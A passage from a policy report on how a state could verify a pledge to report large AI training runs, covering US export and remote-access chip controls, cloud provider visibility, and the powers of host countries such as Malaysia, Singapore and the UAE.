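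Chinese officials objected strongly to the affiliates rule and said it would affect thousands of companies. On 9 October China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The controls included their own 50% ownership test. President Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100%, but the two governments then negotiated a truce. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that the United States had suspended the rule for a year. China suspended its October controls in return.

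BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS says it will consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so the rule may not return in the same form. While the suspension lasts, the list generally covers a listed company's subsidiary only if BIS names the subsidiary too. This may be one reason BIS named Megaspeed's subsidiaries individually in November.

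DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the wider trade truce. China extended several of its own suspensions by two months at the same time. These covered tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Some of these measures are older than the affiliates rule; for example, China put the sixteen companies on its control list in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Their treatment is part of a larger bargain rather than a direct answer to the ownership test.

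An ownership test in State A's pledge should provoke less resistance, because State A would count its own companies' compute rather than cut off another country's. But the American case suggests that other governments may object when a rule covers companies in their territory based on who owns them. Finch's home country might argue that Finch is a domestic company and that Finch's compute is not State A's concern.

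### What a provider can see

Cloud companies vary in what information they require before opening an account. Those that commented on the American plans told BIS that they normally require an email address and a means of payment. A provider renting out a large cluster will know more, since it negotiates the contract and wants to be sure the customer can pay. Each of Alder's clusters, for example, would cost about $58 million at two dollars per chip-hour. But a credit check doesn't identify who will use the model.

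The provider can make a useful estimate of a customer's compute from the bill alone, without opening any of the customer's files. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. The provider can multiply that by 12,000 chips and 100 days to find that one of Alder's clusters can't deliver more than about 10^26 FLOP. At ordinary efficiency, it would deliver about 4 × 10^25.

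Power use can help show what the chips are doing. Alder's cluster would draw about 17 megawatts, including cooling and networking. During a large training run, the chips work together, so power use tends to stay high day and night for weeks, with brief drops when the run pauses to save a copy of the model or recover from a fault. When the chips are used to answer users' questions instead, power use usually rises and falls with users' daily activity.

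Network traffic gives similar clues. During training, the chips constantly exchange results, while fairly little data leaves the building. A cluster that serves the public receives a steady stream of requests from outside and sends back replies. The provider can measure the volume and direction of this traffic even if the customer encrypts it.

These signs are imperfect. When developers train a model to reason, the model spends much of its time writing out answers, so the chips' activity can look like ordinary use. A customer could also try to hide a training run by mixing it with other work or creating artificial traffic. Power and traffic patterns can therefore justify asking questions, but they don't prove a violation. The chip count is harder to disguise because the provider supplies the chips.

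Providers normally use measurements like these to keep machines running and bill customers, and their contracts often forbid them to read the customer's data, code or weights. Even if each of Alder's three providers estimated its own part of the run correctly, none would see a total above the ceiling.

### Cost, privacy and evasion

BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many companies resold cloud services. The low figure assumes 25 affected providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing. BIS expected an identity check to take an employee about 20 minutes.

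*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that the checks would take money and staff away from better security measures. This is a serious objection to checking every foreign customer who rents a small server, but a much weaker one for frontier training, where the rule could apply only to very large rentals. Tencent's Japanese contract alone was worth about seven times BIS's highest estimate of what compliance would cost the whole American industry.

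BIS considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could then rent from the exempt ones. BIS would let a small American reseller adopt its supplier's identification program instead of writing its own. For a training pledge, the amount of compute rented matters more than the size of the company providing it. A pledge could safely exempt a web-hosting firm with a few hundred ordinary servers, but it would need to cover a cloud company with 12,000 H100s even if that company had only twenty employees.

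i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, was particularly concerned about privacy. It told BIS that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm people and businesses that value the security of their information. The group also wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements about the models they trained. The proposal already required providers to limit access to customers' records, and it did not require them to collect national identification numbers, which BIS considered unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

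A rule for large training rentals would need much less personal data, since the customers are companies. They would worry mainly about trade secrets. A competitor could use the size and dates of a run to estimate when Alder's next model will appear, so a government that received this information would have to protect it. Relying on customers' statements would save honest companies trouble, but a company hiding a run would lie.

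Customers may also move to countries without such rules. Companies warned BIS of this before it wrote the proposal. Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University, supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the AI monitoring until allies had agreed to matching rules. That is good advice for the United States, which can no longer monitor a foreign customer who switches to a foreign provider. State A would lose less, because its law still applies to Alder wherever Alder rents compute. It could also forbid Alder to use a provider that refuses to share its records.

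Some commenters expected skilled attackers to get past any identity check, and ITIF pointed out that they may use valid accounts. A hacker can do a lot of damage with a stolen account and one server for a weekend. But a frontier developer needs thousands of chips for months and has to pay tens of millions of dollars for them, which is hard to do with forged documents. A company like Finch is the more realistic danger, because its documents are all genuine and it would pass a check that covered only its name and address.

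### Reports to the customer's home state

If Alder rented its three clusters from American companies under a completed version of the 2024 rule, the Commerce Department might receive three reports, but State A would receive none. BIS wrote the rule to protect the United States, and providers could not share their identity records with third parties unless the law allowed it. A provider might be allowed to answer a request from State A, but it would not have to.

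Tax authorities have dealt with a similar problem in getting records of their residents' accounts from foreign banks. Under a 2010 US law known as FATCA, foreign banks must report accounts held by Americans or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. More than a hundred other countries and territories use the Common Reporting Standard. Each bank reports foreign customers' accounts to its own tax authority, which sends the information to the customers' home countries once a year. For some companies, the bank must also identify the people who control them.

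State A couldn't copy FATCA, since few cloud companies depend on payments from State A. An exchange like the Common Reporting Standard would suit it better. Each provider would report large rentals to its own government, which would forward the report to the home states of the customer and anyone found to be behind the customer. The report would need only the names, the number and type of chips, the location and the dates. From these, State A could calculate that Alder's three clusters could supply a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Yearly reports would arrive too late for a pledge to give prior notice, so providers would have to report soon after signing a contract, as in the 2024 proposal.

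State A could start, without waiting for other governments, by requiring Alder to sign a consent form before it rents compute abroad. The form would let the provider answer State A's questions about the account, and State A could compare the answers with Alder's own declaration. The provider might still refuse to answer, but it could no longer give Alder's privacy as the reason.

A consent form wouldn't help with Finch, because State A has no authority over Finch and Alder wouldn't volunteer that it was behind the rental. State A would learn about that cluster from the provider only if the provider had checked who was behind Finch, and only the provider's own government or the host state could normally require that check.

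## What does the American remote access rule of November 2026 do?

State A has no authority over a foreign provider that rents chips to Finch, but the United States has some leverage over almost every such provider because nearly all of them buy American-designed chips. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has used that leverage to control which companies can rent the chips.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

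American export law deals mainly with things that cross a border, such as a crate of chips or a program that someone abroad downloads. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through a grid or a cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm. BIS also took the view that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they couldn't download it or obtain its code.

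After BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, these opinions let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS could have prevented much of this by adding conditions to the export licenses of foreign data centers, but Tan found in May 2026 that it had not historically done so.

The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. In it, the Bureau also told cloud companies to watch for customers from certain countries who wanted to rent computing to train such a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

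The new rule formally rescinds most of it, including the control on weights. The US government therefore no longer tries to stop a finished model from being sent home over a network, and relies instead on controlling the chips used to train it.

### How section 744.24 works

The main new control is section 744.24 of the American export regulations. Suppose Alder were a Chinese company and a Japanese provider had ordered 12,000 H100s to rent to it.

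The rule applies to the supply of the chips, not to the rental contract. Anyone who ships the chips to Japan needs a license, whether the chips come from the United States or another country. BIS can do this under its existing powers because it already regulates advanced chips wherever they go. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 opinion considerably without reversing it, since using someone else's chip remotely is still not an export in itself.

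The seller needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 customer-check proposal. Under the rule, sellers and data centers should investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

The rule can apply even if the Japanese provider doesn't deal with Alder directly. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a restricted company, so selling through a reseller would make no difference if the provider knew about Alder.

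A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 lists countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. A Singapore subsidiary of Alder would therefore count as Chinese. Finch would probably pass the parent test, but the rule might still cover the deal through the words "indirect" and "for", because Finch would be renting the chips for Alder. The seller would have to know about the private contract between Finch and Alder.

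The control starts at a certain amount of computing power, and a provider can't stay below it by dividing the chips among connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule combines the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. It also appears to combine the computing power rented by all restricted customers at a site. If so, ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would together be over the limit.

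The rule also covers changes after the sale. If the Japanese provider rented its chips to a Japanese bank and switched to Alder a year later, it would need a license for the switch, even though no chips had moved. The requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original purchase, so the rule comes close to regulating the service itself.

Foreign-made products with only a small share of American content are usually exempt from US export rules. BIS has also removed this exemption for servers that contain a controlled chip when the server maker knows about the prohibited use.

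Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would affect a provider's next chip order more than the chips it already has. A provider that plans to grow will take this seriously, but one that has all the chips it wants might keep its Chinese tenant until the hardware wears out.

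BIS will review license applications case by case, with no stated presumption of denial. How strict the rule is in practice will depend on those decisions, and BIS has published no results yet.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, need no license. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives TikTok's local operations as an example of what the exception might cover. But ByteDance, TikTok's owner, also trains frontier language models, and it can use the same chips for both. Without the exception, a provider would need to know only who the customer was and how many chips it had. To rely on the exception, the provider must also know what the chips are doing, which providers generally say they don't monitor.

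### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The control applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 can perform about 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,830. The result is the same for 8-bit operations, because the chip can perform twice as many of them per second.

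Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,830 gives about 758 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule in January that offers a rough check. The rule treats the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory, as having a TPP below 21,000.

At full speed, 758 H100s perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Training runs usually achieve much less, and at the 40% utilization assumed for Alder's clusters, the figure is 3.0 × 10^17. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The cluster would fill about 95 servers and draw roughly one megawatt. At two dollars per chip-hour, the 90 days would cost about $3.3 million.

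The table compares the threshold with two of the known Chinese rentals and one of Alder's clusters, assuming a TPP of 36,000 per Blackwell chip.

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 758 H100 | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell | 83 million | 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| One of Alder's clusters | 12,000 H100 | 190 million | 16 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
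| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200 | 540 million | 45 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The threshold is far below what a frontier developer would want. A cluster just under it would need almost 13 months to deliver 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to deliver 10^26. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says the rule covers almost any AI data center. That seems right for sites with Chinese tenants, since one megawatt is a small fraction of the power a modern AI data center uses.

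A low threshold leaves room for error, because the rule will still cover the clusters developers need if they learn to train dangerous models with a tenth of today's compute. But the rule also covers many companies that are far from the frontier, such as a Chinese bank that rents 800 chips in Singapore to run a customer-service model. BIS partly intends this, because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

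### Licenses for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. Earlier press reports named seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. The Secretary of Commerce can still add other countries. The rule also restores older license requirements for several dozen more countries.

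Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the license for the five countries. In return, the shipments must be reported monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Morrison Foerster writes that the company that exports or transfers the chips must file these reports.

Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring in chips freely while a local competitor has to apply and wait. A Singaporean company might lose business this way even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

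The exception for American companies applies only to the country license. An American provider in Malaysia that wanted to rent 12,000 H100s to a Chinese company would still need a license under section 744.24.

### What the rule does not cover

The rule's largest gap is in the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a company for use in Virginia, no export takes place, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. The rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting those chips. Tan thinks this probably happens already but found little information about it. Before BIS issued the rule, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to look at American ones.

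Chips that US law doesn't reach are another gap, though a small one for now. US jurisdiction extends to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and BIS has warned that these may include some AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. A data center in Malaysia with Chinese chips might still ignore the US rules, particularly if it didn't expect to buy from Nvidia again. Few data centers could use Chinese chips this way today, because Chinese suppliers are short of AI chips to export.

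A customer can also stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals among providers. Sixteen rentals of 750 H100s each would provide as many chips as one of Alder's clusters. If the sixteen providers were unrelated, each would be under the limit and might not know about the other rentals.

Splitting the work this way is inconvenient because connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Developers can have distant sites exchange results less often, but this makes the work somewhat less efficient. It isn't clear whether sites connected by the customer's own software, rather than by the providers' networks, would count as linked data centers. Even if they did, a provider could hardly have "knowledge" of a link the customer had set up privately.

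### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would address the gap in American export controls by treating remote access to a controlled chip as a kind of export. BIS could then regulate a rental directly, whether the data center was in Virginia or Malaysia, without waiting for a shipment or a change in the chips' use.

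Before the bill could prohibit any rental, BIS would have to write regulations, which could require providers to confirm that a customer was unrestricted or had a license. BIS could seek civil or criminal penalties against providers that broke the regulations. Under the November rule, BIS relies heavily on a provider's need for more chips. The bill would let it penalize a provider that needed none, although collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American business would be difficult.

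An earlier version passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package but stalled in the Senate. The current bill went to the Senate Banking Committee in January 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that the Senate had voted on it. As IAPS complained, the Senate's own version covers only raw infrastructure, which would leave out managed training platforms.

The rule could help or hurt the bill's chances. Senators may feel less urgency now that BIS has dealt with data centers abroad, where the best-documented Chinese rentals are. But if Chinese companies move their work to Virginia, the bill's supporters will have a much stronger example than they had in January.

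### The first weeks

Some effects began before BIS published anything. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. This quota was a supplier's commercial condition and works differently from the rule. A provider with 12,000 H100s could presumably meet it while renting 49% of them to Chinese customers, but those 5,880 chips would be almost eight times BIS's threshold.

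Chinese cloud companies and AI developers tried to secure capacity abroad before the rule came out, according to a Reuters report of 12 November that 황 cites. Anyone who announces a limit on foreign compute in advance can expect a similar rush. The 90-day deadline reduces the benefit of rushing, because it covers data centers that were already serving Chinese companies when the rule came out.

Some operators depend heavily on one or two tenants. DayOne, a Singapore company with data centers in Johor, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer and 84.3% from its top two. Reuters believes the largest is ByteDance. In October DayOne raised about $3.67 billion in additional financing to expand in Johor. The rating agency S&P expects lower rents, lost customers and extra capital spending to make it harder for operators to repay their debts, according to Caixin's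 *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026).

Operators started looking for new tenants within days. On 25 November, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that rents for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, were falling. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said in the article that Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US". The rule is a plausible cause of the price fall, but a week of prices is weak evidence, and rents for a new chip tend to fall anyway as supply grows.

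China objected immediately. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also called for the two sides to settle their differences through consultation. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump was days away, which may explain some of this restraint.

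Southeast Asian governments were more accommodating. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data center operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026) writes in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that projects counting on Chinese demand are now at risk.

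Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and discussing its scope with American authorities. The ministries wanted to find a way to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to advanced chips. They also said they did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

### The argument over cloud controls

Supporters of cloud controls mainly argue for consistency. If a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, they see little sense in letting that company use it remotely. A language model can be trained equally well wherever the chips are, although some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need the hardware on site. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule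 Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

They also see a commercial and diplomatic benefit. American developers have spent billions of dollars on models that Chinese competitors could match sooner with rented American chips. China also has less reason to bargain for permission to buy chips while its companies can rent better ones abroad. Nvidia disputes the commercial benefit, contending that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

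China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered the affiliates rule with controls on rare earths. Tan points out that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. The November rule hurts some of the same Chinese companies, so China has a similar motive to respond and still has the means.

Tan also argues that the United States can use this leverage only once. If it had waited, it could have cut off Chinese developers suddenly in a crisis, but acting now encourages China to make its own chips sooner. This argument is less convincing for the rule BIS actually issued, because BIS decides case by case and can grant many licenses at first and fewer later. But the pressure on China to make its own chips is hard to undo, whatever BIS does with the licenses.

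Another objection is that the rule could reduce American intelligence on Chinese developers. American law allows the government to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so a Chinese developer using an American cloud may reveal something about its progress. But Tan believes Chinese companies prefer third countries for this reason. Most of the large known rentals were with Japanese or Southeast Asian providers, from which the American government could learn less. If the rule pushes Chinese developers toward data centers in the United States, American agencies might learn more than before.

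Some critics doubt that the rentals were large enough to matter. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model, but the shortfall is probably closer to one order of magnitude, since Anthropic now trains most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The Tencent and ByteDance clusters have no such shortfall.

Enforcement is also in doubt. US government auditors have found that BIS already struggles to monitor physical shipments, so providers will have to do much of the customer checking. That raises their costs, and some may decide that Chinese chips are less trouble. Oddly, the BIS press release describes the rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan's report of 16 November quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written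 itself.

Lawyers also disagree with the government about what the law allowed before the rule. The rule makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Wiley reads American export controls as not barring these data centers from renting compute to Chinese companies before November 2026.

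The dispute may depend partly on the meaning of "for". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), in its guidance of 31 May, applied the older license requirement to advanced chips "for" a company with Chinese headquarters. If a Malaysian provider bought chips because ByteDance had promised to rent them all, someone could argue that the chips were for ByteDance from the start. Under the same guidance, bona fide data center operators did not have to stop their ongoing activities if they were otherwise following the rules. Many providers relied on the older understanding when they signed long contracts, so penalizing them now would seem unfair. It would also encourage other companies to keep quiet about arrangements that are currently legal.

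### What State A could borrow

State A couldn't copy the rule's basic mechanism, because it doesn't supply the chips. State A also needs that mechanism less, since it can require Alder to get permission before renting a large cluster anywhere in the world, and Alder can't claim it didn't know what the chips were for.

Some of the wording would still be useful. If State A's pledge covered compute supplied directly or indirectly, to or for Alder and its subsidiaries, it would cover resellers and proxies. The provision on later changes of use would also help, because Alder might rent a cluster to answer users' questions, which the pledge allows without notice, and switch it to training six months later. State A should be told about the switch as well as the original contract.

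The threshold needs more adjustment. BIS measures how fast a cluster can calculate, whereas State A has promised to report runs above a total of 10^26 FLOP. Anyone can work out a cluster's speed from an order form before training starts, so State A could use a speed threshold to decide which rentals Alder must declare, and then compare each run's total with the ceiling. If it chose BIS's figure, Alder would need 43 rentals just under the threshold to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Together they would cost about $140 million, which Alder would find hard to keep out of its accounts.

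State A would also have to add up clusters differently from BIS, which combines data centers that work together as one system. Alder's three clusters need not be connected, since Alder can use them one after another. This hardly matters for BIS, because each cluster is sixteen times over the BIS threshold. But each cluster is below the ceiling in State A's pledge, so State A must count all the compute that goes into the same model, wherever and whenever Alder uses it.

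The rule is far from a pledge by the United States to report its own frontier runs. It exempts American companies from the five-country license, and those are the companies the government would need to watch to keep such a pledge. The monthly shipment reports would help because they could show how many chips American companies have in those countries, but they wouldn't show which model the chips were training.

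The rule may be most useful to State A's partners as a source of evidence about concealment. The earlier rentals were legal, so they revealed little about it. After 17 February 2027, a provider that serves such a customer without a license will have a strong reason to hide it, and the United States will have to find out how many of these providers it can detect.

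## What can the countries that host the data centers do?

Neither the United States nor State A can search a Malaysian data center without Malaysia's permission. Only the host state can, on its own authority, enter the building, seize the provider's records, question the staff or order the power shut off.

The host can also act before anything has gone wrong. A data center needs land, building permits, a grid connection and often tax relief. A government that grants these can require the operator to record who its large customers are, report any rental above a certain size and admit inspectors. Such conditions would cover Finch as well as Alder, because a host can regulate tenants of any nationality on its territory. But the host needs a law that allows it to impose these conditions, and a reason to use that law.

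### What Malaysia asks of its data centers

About 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centers are operating, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysia's rules have changed quickly, mostly under American pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that the trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country.

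Malaysia's government was still fairly relaxed that June, when the four Chinese engineers with their hard drives made the news. The trade ministry said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It added that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions", although nobody could lawfully get around export controls.

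On 14 July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exporting advanced AI chips or shipping them through the country. According to the trade ministry (MITI)'s *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the rule covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 (less than a third of an H100's) and some weaker data-center chips. At least 30 days before shipment, the exporter must send the ministry a form with the buyer's name, the final destination and the intended use. The ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The rule also applies in free-trade zones.

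An individual who deliberately breaks this law faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum fine for a company is 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), less than 2% of what 12,000 new H100s would cost.

The rule may also be narrower than the ministry believes. Its legal basis is a power to control goods that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Under the interpretation in Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm article, exporters must give notice only when they know or suspect such a use. The ministry treats the rule as covering every AI chip shipment, and in November 2025 the minister told parliament that all exports and transit of AI chips required a permit, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Practises Neutral, Inclusive Approach to AI Chip Access* (2025). An exporter might contest the ministry's interpretation.

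For State A, the bigger problem is that the rule applies only when chips leave the country or pass through it. Importing them requires no permit, as the ministry confirmed in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). If Alder rented a cluster in Johor for 100 days, the chips would stay in place and nobody would have to notify the government.

The law that Malaysia began considering in November 2026 would fill part of this gap. Companies that want to build data centers would have to disclose each site's operator, its location, and the number of AI chips they will bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (Reuters, 2026). The government would then know that a site in Johor had 12,000 H100s, but the disclosures wouldn't include Alder's name or the length of its contract, both of which State A would need.

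The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has since said that operators need not declare chips that fall outside US export controls, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). That makes sense for a government worried about American sanctions, but under State A's pledge a FLOP counts the same whoever made the chip, so the declarations could miss a cluster of uncontrolled Chinese chips. Johari also said the ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China.

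The government also wants to compare declared chips with each site's power consumption. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that real power use varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. Alder's 12,000 H100s would draw about 17 megawatts at full load. If the meter showed 14 megawatts, then 2,000 chips might have been shipped to China or might have been idle that week, and someone would have to count the chips on site to find out which.

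Malaysia's treatment of Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, shows how much a host country's response depends on having a suitable law. On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He told reporters that if the company bought chips for its own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". The next day the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, which Malaysian law does cover. The ministry announced no similar inquiry into who had been using the chips inside Malaysia.

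Tan Ai Leng reports that after the United States listed Megaspeed and six related firms, Malaysia's investment agency was told to advise every operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. This notice is not a ban, and it works only against companies that someone has already identified. On 30 November Johari urged Nvidia to be more open about its buyers because Malaysia needed the information to enforce its rules. Malaysia can enter any data center on its territory, but it was asking for Nvidia's help to identify which ones to enter.

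### What a host stands to gain or lose

Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. A government that depends so heavily on one industry will hesitate to ask the industry's customers awkward questions, especially if Thailand or Indonesia might not ask them.

Malaysia also wants to stay on good terms with both China and the United States. It has sought access to both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, and it says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. It has a practical reason to favor the United States, which was the largest foreign investor across all industries in those nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

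The possible loss of chips has already affected lending. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers said on 13 November, before the remote access rule took effect, that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled. A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". These are industry estimates made during a bad month, but they help explain why Malaysia told operators to comply with a foreign rule it had no duty to enforce.

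Even a willing host would have to choose where to look. Malaysian officials expect data centers to need up to 8.39 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). One of Alder's clusters would account for 0.2% of that demand. Without a tip from State A or a duty on operators to report large rentals, Malaysia would have little reason to notice the cluster.

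### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore's official position is close to Malaysia's, in that it doesn't see itself as bound to enforce another country's unilateral controls. But in March 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged the men had lied to the suppliers about where the servers would end up. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and Singapore's government didn't know their final destination.

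The fraud charge let Singapore act without adopting the American rule. A similar charge would help State A if Finch had lied to its provider about who would use a cluster, but not if the provider had never asked.

Singapore has more control over new data centers than Malaysia does because it is short of land and power. It stopped approving them for about three years and has since made companies compete for limited capacity. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants, including Microsoft, the Chinese data-center company GDS and a consortium with ByteDance. That is enough for fewer than five clusters like Alder's. A government that hands out capacity in such small amounts can easily require companies to report large training runs as a condition of the award.

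In the United Arab Emirates, most of the relevant conditions come from an agreement with the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is to include OpenAI's cluster, and the UAE promised to align its security rules with America's. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

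G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the Emirati government could probably stop a run by Alder with a phone call. But if the government wanted to keep a run secret, State A's partners would have nobody independent to ask, because it is close to the operator and also controls the police. In Singapore, a provider, a prosecutor and a court would each have to agree to keep the run secret.

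Data centers in the Gulf also face a physical risk that those in Southeast Asia have so far avoided. In 2026, drones hit or landed near Amazon's cloud facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain (Stark and Wilkie, 2026, *Sovereign 2.0*). Such an attack would give Alder a legitimate reason to move a half-finished model to another country overnight. State A's rules would have to allow the move but still require prompt notice of where the run had gone.

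### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose State A orders a foreign provider to hand over its records of Alder's account. Even if the provider wants to help, the host country's law may forbid it. In Switzerland, giving a business secret to a foreign authority can be a crime, and so can carrying out an official act for a foreign state without permission. An inspector from State A who visited a data center in Zurich without that permission could be prosecuted.

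Other countries have blocking statutes, which forbid people to comply with certain foreign demands. A French law from 1968 makes it an offense to send commercial or technical information abroad for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. France has rarely enforced this law, but the maximum penalty includes six months in prison. France also certifies cloud services partly for their protection against extraterritorial foreign laws, as Stark and Wilkie note. Alder could choose a certified provider for legitimate reasons, and State A would still find it harder to get the records.

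China's Data Security Law of 2021 is broader. Under Article 36, organizations and individuals in China need official approval before they give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. A provider in Shanghai would need this approval to give such data to State A's regulator, if the regulator counted as a law-enforcement agency. The article also provides for China to handle foreign requests under treaties it has joined.

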